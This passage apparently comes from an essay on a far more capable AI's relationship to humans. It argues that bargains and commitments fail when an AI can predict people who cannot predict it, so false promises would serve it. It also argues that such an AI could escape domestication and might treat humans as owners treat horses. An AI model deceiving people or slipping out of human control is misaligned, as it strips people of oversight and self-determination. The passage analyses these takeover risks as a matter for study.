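A large gap in ability also weakens the case from decision theory. The traveller in the desert pays because the driver can tell beforehand whether she will. A far stronger AI could predict people very well, but they couldn't predict it, so a false promise would serve it as well as a true one. The right to refuse a partner means little if there is only one partner and it can take what it wants. Domestication depends on controlling breeding, so people couldn't domesticate an AI that controlled its own reproduction.

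A little kindness, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people can offer or threaten. Many of the horses left in rich countries are there because somebody is fond of them. They are often well fed and comfortable, but their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and when to put them down.
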